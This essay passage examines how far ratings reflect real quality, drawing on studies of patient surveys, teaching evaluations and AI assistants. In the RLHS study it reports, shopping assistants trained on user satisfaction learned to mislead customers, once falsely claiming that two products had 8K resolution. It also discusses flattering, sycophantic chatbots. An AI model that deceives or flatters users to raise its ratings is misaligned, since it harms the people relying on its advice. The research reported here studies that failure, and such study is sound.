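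So people can find these mistakes, but the ratings barely reflect them. Raters may have missed the mistakes, or noticed them and thought them unimportant, and the numbers do not show which. Asking raters afterwards whether the answer contained a mistake would help to settle that. The result also applies only to the kind of mistake the company planted, since someone who misses a wrong dose may object to advice about the wrong illness. The checkers' 90 per cent detection rate means little without their rate of false alarms, because a checker who flags every answer catches every mistake.

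Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, ran an experiment of this kind with 800 people. Each saw a picture with a short moral scenario, an AI model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's reasoning. The researchers planted a flaw in some of the reasoning and left the rest sound. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

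| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Some participants reported errors even in sound reasoning. Assuming that 15.5 per cent would report an error whatever they read, only about 28 per cent of the others noticed a missing step, compared with about 63 per cent for a contradiction. Park and colleagues emphasise that trust correlated closely with agreement (0.82), but trust also fell with every type of flaw, and fell most for the flaws that people found easiest to see. Participants who missed a flaw trusted the system almost as much (3.12) as those who had read sound reasoning.

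The experiment also shows some problems with planted flaws. Participants answered the question about errors first, which probably made them more alert than ordinary users would be. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to mention, in which case readers were right not to object. Checkers' performance can also depend on their instructions. AI models asked to check the reasoning caught 31 per cent of the missing steps when given a general question and 79 per cent when the question listed the types of error, with the same rate of false alarms.

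Because hospitals can't ethically give patients worse treatment to see whether they complain, researchers can instead use filmed consultations or study temporary improvements, such as the extra effort Tanzanian doctors made when an observer arrived.

### Watching what happens under pressure

Planted mistakes test the raters, but an organisation that rewards high ratings also needs to know how the people being rated will respond to the reward. To find out, it should measure both the ratings and an outcome that it never rewards, before it introduces the reward and again each time it increases it, preferably alongside a comparison group that gets no reward. If the ratings keep rising while the outcome stalls or falls, that is a warning sign, and the same pattern appears in the over-optimisation curve for reward models.

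Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tracked both measures while training AI shopping assistants. Each customer needed a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant which products had it. The researchers scored the customer's true benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a product with the feature, the score was the lowest price of any such product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable model cost $400 scored 0.8.

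A language model played the customers and judged the service right after each conversation. As the assistant trained on these judgements, satisfaction rose steadily but true benefit fell below zero, so customers would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. In one conversation, the trained assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

Outside a laboratory, outcomes also change for reasons unrelated to the reward. A hospital that becomes popular may attract sicker patients, so its death rate rises along with its ratings. A comparison group helps identify such changes, as it did when patients' scores also rose at hospitals outside Medicare's payment scheme. An outcome may also stall because it is already close to the best possible, or because the organisation has improved something the outcome does not measure, such as the food. If staff learn that managers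 are watching the outcome, they may start working to improve that number too.

### Comparing raters with trained observers

Trained observers can score the same service that ordinary raters score, on the same scale and as close as possible to the same time. For each item, the researcher then calculates the average gap and the correlation between the two groups' scores. Here is an invented example with four nurseries, scored from 1 to 7.

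| Nursery | Greeting, observers | Greeting, parents | Naps, observers | Naps, parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Parents score both greeting and nap supervision one point higher than observers do on average. Their greeting scores are always exactly one point above the observers' scores, so the correlation between the two is 1. Parents never see nap supervision, and their scores for it have a correlation of 0 with the observers' scores. Reporting only the average gap would hide this difference.

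*Vibe Visualizing* (2026) reports that people with little experience of making charts rated their satisfaction with ChatGPT's work at 3.93 out of 5, although its charts had an average of 2.4 design flaws. This gap is ambiguous, because participants may have missed the flaws or may have been pleased to get a better chart than they could have made themselves. Finding out whether satisfaction tracked quality would require comparing the ratings of people whose charts had many flaws with the ratings of people whose charts had few. Participants did notice some problems, and made 16 attempts to remove clutter, 11 of which failed.

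A low correlation can come from problems with the observers' scores rather than errors by the ordinary raters. If the observers' scores are unreliable, the correlation will be low even for perfect raters, so it helps to have two observers and check that they agree. Observers may also miss things that matter to users, as annotators probably did when they read transcripts of the Alexa conversations.

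### Predicting later results

Another test is whether ratings predict later results. The researcher also needs to measure anything else that could have influenced both, such as students' grades or patients' health on arrival. A university, for example, could check whether students of highly rated lecturers do better the following year than students with the same grades whose lecturers had lower ratings.

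If 1 stands for ratings, 2 for grades and 3 for later results, the correlation between ratings and later results with grades held fixed is

(r₁₃ − r₁₂r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₂₃²))

Suppose that grades correlate at 0.5 with both ratings and later results. If ratings and later results correlate at 0.25, the formula gives zero, so the ratings contain no information about later results beyond what the grades contain. If they correlate at 0.40, the formula gives 0.20, so the ratings add some information.

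Holding grades fixed can also hide good teaching. A lecturer who explains calculus well may improve both this year's grades and next year's results, so comparing only students with equal grades leaves out part of that benefit. It is better to hold the lecturer's leniency fixed, or to use marks from an exam that someone else graded.

A researcher studying an AI assistant can hold agreement fixed by looking only at answers that contradict the user. If users rate correct contradictions no higher than mistaken ones, they are not rewarding accuracy in the cases where they most need it.

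### Asking better questions

A question about overall satisfaction leaves raters to decide what counts. Telling them what should count may not help, since reminding students did not weaken the link between grades and ratings. Asking about particular events leaves raters less to decide.

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, developed eight statements about a chatbot's behaviour, including whether it disagreed with the user's points or flattered the user too much. Over three studies, 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and someone else and rated the chatbot. In the later studies, the researchers instructed some chatbots to flatter users and others to challenge them, and the flattering ones scored higher for sycophancy.

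The statements fell into three groups. People tended to like chatbots that seemed excited about the conversation and dislike those that seemed desperate to please, and their reactions to uncritical agreement were mixed. A single satisfaction score would blend these reactions. But the participants were reading about other people's problems, and flattery is probably easier to recognise when someone else is receiving it.

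In hospitals, questions about specific events cover only what patients can see, and staff may learn to perform the actions a survey asks about. A nurse whose ward gets credit for explaining medicines can simply recite the leaflet. The evidence that specific questions are better than general ones is also weaker than their supporters suggest. *Patient experience surveys are vital in the twenty-first century* cites the 2013 review of 55 studies in their defence, but the later review by King and colleagues found that overall satisfaction was sometimes associated with better safety too.

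The wording of survey statements also affects ratings. In the Nigerian experiment, reported in *Bias in patient satisfaction surveys* (2018), Dunsch, Evans and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,200 patients to positively or negatively worded statements. Satisfaction averaged 95 per cent with positive wording and 87 per cent with negative wording, and the gap on one question was 19 percentage points. The researchers conclude that high reported satisfaction probably overstates the quality of care.

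The experiment does not show which figure is closer to the truth. Suppose that a share *a* of patients agree with any statement and the rest answer truthfully, with a share *s* of them satisfied. Then

*a* + (1 − *a*)*s* = 0.95

(1 − *a*)*s* = 0.87

which gives *a* = 0.08 and *s* = 0.946. If the patients who agree with everything are as satisfied as the others, the positive wording was almost exactly right. If they are all unhappy people being polite, the true figure is 87 per cent. Using both kinds of statement at least reveals how many answers depend on the wording. It will not change the ranking of clinics unless politeness is more common at some clinics than at others.

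The Greek trial by Aletras and colleagues compared answer formats rather than positive and negative statements, and found no consistent sign that patients agreed with whatever they read. The patients filled in the form privately and put it in a sealed box, so they had less reason to be polite. The format had little effect overall, but it shifted the average answer to two questions, about waiting for a bed and nurses' instructions, by roughly 0.7 to 1.2 points on a five-point scale. A hospital that changes its questionnaire therefore cannot safely compare the new answers with last year's. In a small pilot, the form with answers fitted to each question took slightly longer to complete, about seven minutes instead of six.

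Asking people about others can change the result far more. *A Social Network Approach to the Estimation of Perceived Quality* found that estimating dissatisfaction indirectly at one cancer hospital, from what people know of others, gave a rate 20 times as high as asking them directly. People may have been too polite when asked directly, but they also hear more about complaints than about satisfaction, and according to the paper, the indirect estimate may be biased too.

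### Waiting before asking

Older studies suggest that students' ratings of a course would hardly change if they were asked later, after they had used what they learned. *The Relationship Between Student and Alumni Ratings of Teachers* (Centra, 1973) found that current students' ratings of 23 teachers correlated at 0.75 with those of people who had graduated about five years earlier. Marsh and Hocevar (1991) describe a study that asked the same students twice, at the end of a course and again at least a year after they graduated. The two sets of class averages correlated at 0.83, and their overall level was nearly the same.

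Centra took the agreement as a sign that students' ratings partly reflect the long-term effects of teaching. But graduates may just remember which lecturers they liked. Even an engineer who uses calculus every week may not know how much of her skill she owes to one first-year course. Stable ratings are therefore not necessarily accurate, and these studies did not compare the ratings with what students had learned.

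In a more recent experiment with a shorter delay, Erica De Bruin, Ann Owen and Stephen Wu randomly varied whether students rated a course at the end of the semester or in the next one (Hamilton College, 2025). The delay reduced the number of replies, especially from students who had been about to graduate. The drop was smaller among Black, Hispanic and multiracial students than among white students, so the racial mix of respondents was closer to that of the student body. Hamilton College also reports that women received less positive comments than men, regardless of when students wrote them.

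The delay may not have caused the whole drop in replies. According to Student Voice AI's *Who responds to student evaluations?*, a blog post from a company that analyses student surveys, students in the end-of-semester groups had to wait two extra weeks for their grades if they did not fill in the form. Students in the delayed group already had their grades, so they faced no such penalty. The experiment also did not test whether later ratings match learning better.

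### Showing raters the consequences

Waiting helps only if raters learn something in the meantime. Liang and colleagues tested what happens when people learn how a decision turned out. Each of 200 participants shopped with one of two AI assistants and rated it. Only those who bought a product then learned whether it met their needs. All participants rated the assistant again, and buyers could return the product. One assistant had been trained on immediate ratings, and the other on ratings that took a simulated outcome into account.

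| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings did not distinguish the two assistants, although one left customers much worse off. Once ratings took into account a single fact about the purchase, they differed by more than a point. Training on simulated outcomes also made immediate ratings more informative. They correlated with true benefit for the assistant trained this way, but showed no detectable correlation for the other. An honest assistant gives customers a fairly accurate idea of what they are buying, so their first impressions better reflect how much they will benefit.

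*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found a similar change when people learned whether a chatbot's answers about gardening, maths and medicine were correct. Their trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one.

To train the better assistant, Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate what would happen after each purchase. The simulation did not depend on what the assistant had told the customer, so the assistant could not improve the result by exaggerating. But if the simulation is wrong, training will reward the wrong advice. The simulation could use a complete table of the shop's product features, but no such table exists for a user wondering whether to leave her husband. Liang and colleagues accept that more complicated decisions will need more elaborate simulations. A language model also supplied the ratings for training, so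 the experiment with people tests the finished assistants, not training on human ratings.

### Helping raters check

Raters could also judge answers better if the answers were easier to check. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested this with a chatbot's claims about visitors to an online shop. Of three groups of 30 people, one saw only the claims, one also saw the code behind them, and one saw citations that explained each step of the calculation in ordinary words and charts.

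When all ten claims were correct, people rated their accuracy, on a scale from −3 to +3, at 0.93 with no explanation, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with citations. The citations seem to have helped, but code raised the ratings almost as much, even though 17 of the 30 people who saw it were beginners at programming or had never done any. Some of them may have been reassured by seeing code they could not read.

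In another experiment with new participants, four of the ten claims were wrong. In one, the chatbot had rounded 1,844 up to 2,000, and in another it presented a figure for visitors of all ages as the figure for those aged 45 to 70. People who saw citations rated the wrong claims as less accurate than people who saw code or no explanation. But the display also marked the mistakes in red, so participants may have followed the colour without checking the calculation. If the software had missed a mistake, they would have seen a reassuring citation instead. Showing people wrong claims with citations but no red marks would show how much they can check for themselves.

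### Adjusting for who answers

Hospitals and universities can adjust ratings for patients' or students' characteristics by comparing the actual rating with the one those characteristics predict, much as value-added models adjust exam results. This can make comparisons fairer when groups use the scale differently. MDedge's *Gender and racial biases in Press Ganey patient satisfaction surveys* cites research in which Asian patients were more likely to choose the middle of a scale but no more likely to change doctors. A clinic with many Asian patients might therefore score lower for the same care.

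But a group may also give low scores because it gets worse care, and then the adjustment hides the problem. Ratings alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so a hospital needs other evidence, such as treatment records or how long patients in each group waited for pain relief.

Some influences on ratings are too irregular to correct with a formula. *Student evaluations of teaching (mostly) do not measure teaching effectiveness* argues that nobody can adjust for gender bias in student ratings because it depends on too many factors. One of them may be when in the semester students give the ratings. *Gender Bias and Temporal Effects in Standard Evaluations of Teaching* describes a study that surveyed introductory economics classes three times in a semester and found that female instructors' ratings fell relative to male instructors' after students got their first exam back. A correction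 based on ratings from the start of the semester would be too small by the end.

### Combining ratings with other evidence

Each remedy leaves some errors in place, so most guidance recommends combining ratings with other measures. For clinics, the World Bank suggests adding mystery patients, written test cases, inspections and patients' outcomes. *Student Course and Teacher Evaluations* (2020), from the US association of public health schools (ASPPH), advises judging teaching separately from students' experience of it, using colleagues' observations and improvements in students' work. It also suggests ratings from alumni and employers, but these also measure approval and may share some of the same errors.

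Some universities have already changed their rules. The University of Southern California now evaluates teaching largely through peer review and uses student ratings only to help measure students' engagement, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Colleges Are Getting Smarter About Student Evaluations. Here's How* (2019). Hamilton requires several kinds of evidence for promotion and forbids departments to use student feedback to compare lecturers. But peer review takes up colleagues' time, and a smooth lecture may charm them as easily as it charms students. The case for combining measures is strongest where someone has tested the combination, as the Measures of Effective Teaching project did by randomly assigning classes.

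A second measure can also change what people do. In the example of the carer, a full bonus for ratings cut her treatment effort from 0.67 to 0.47. Suppose her employer also pays her *k* for each unit of treatment that inspectors observe. Her best choices become

*t* = 0.667 − 0.2*s* + 1.333*k*

*h* = 0.667 + *s* − 0.667*k*

With the full bonus (*s* = 1), a modest payment of *k* = 0.15 for treatment is enough to undo the harm in this example. It brings treatment back to 0.67, while hospitality is 1.57, still more than double its level without a bonus. But the inspectors have to observe the treatment itself, because if they only count the boxes she ticks on a form, the employer is paying her for ticking boxes instead of for treatment.

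### When the outcome measure is wrong

Defenders of ratings can object that outcome measures are imperfect too. Lecturers can drill students for an exam, and surgeons can improve their patients' survival rate by refusing difficult cases. If ratings and outcomes disagree, the outcome measure may be at fault.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded language models for being correct instead of for convincing a judge, accuracy increased, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On questions about a long passage, the models had learned to pick the right answer without learning to explain it, and judges often said they were unsure. The judges were reacting to a real weakness, since someone who must defend an answer to her boss needs a good explanation as well as the right conclusion. On programming tasks, however, the same change made judges more confident and better at telling correct answers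 from incorrect ones.

Measuring a different outcome can even reverse the conclusion. If the Air Force Academy had looked only at the calculus exam and not at later courses, it would have judged that its ratings worked.

A gap is therefore a reason to look at individual cases. A hospital whose ratings rise while more patients return within a month could read the files of satisfied patients who came back. It might find that nurses had spent their time being pleasant instead of explaining the medicines, which would be evidence against the ratings. Or it might find that nurses had told patients more clearly when to seek help, and that some came back in time to have an infection treated. In that case the patients were right to be pleased, and the hospital should stop counting every return as a failure.
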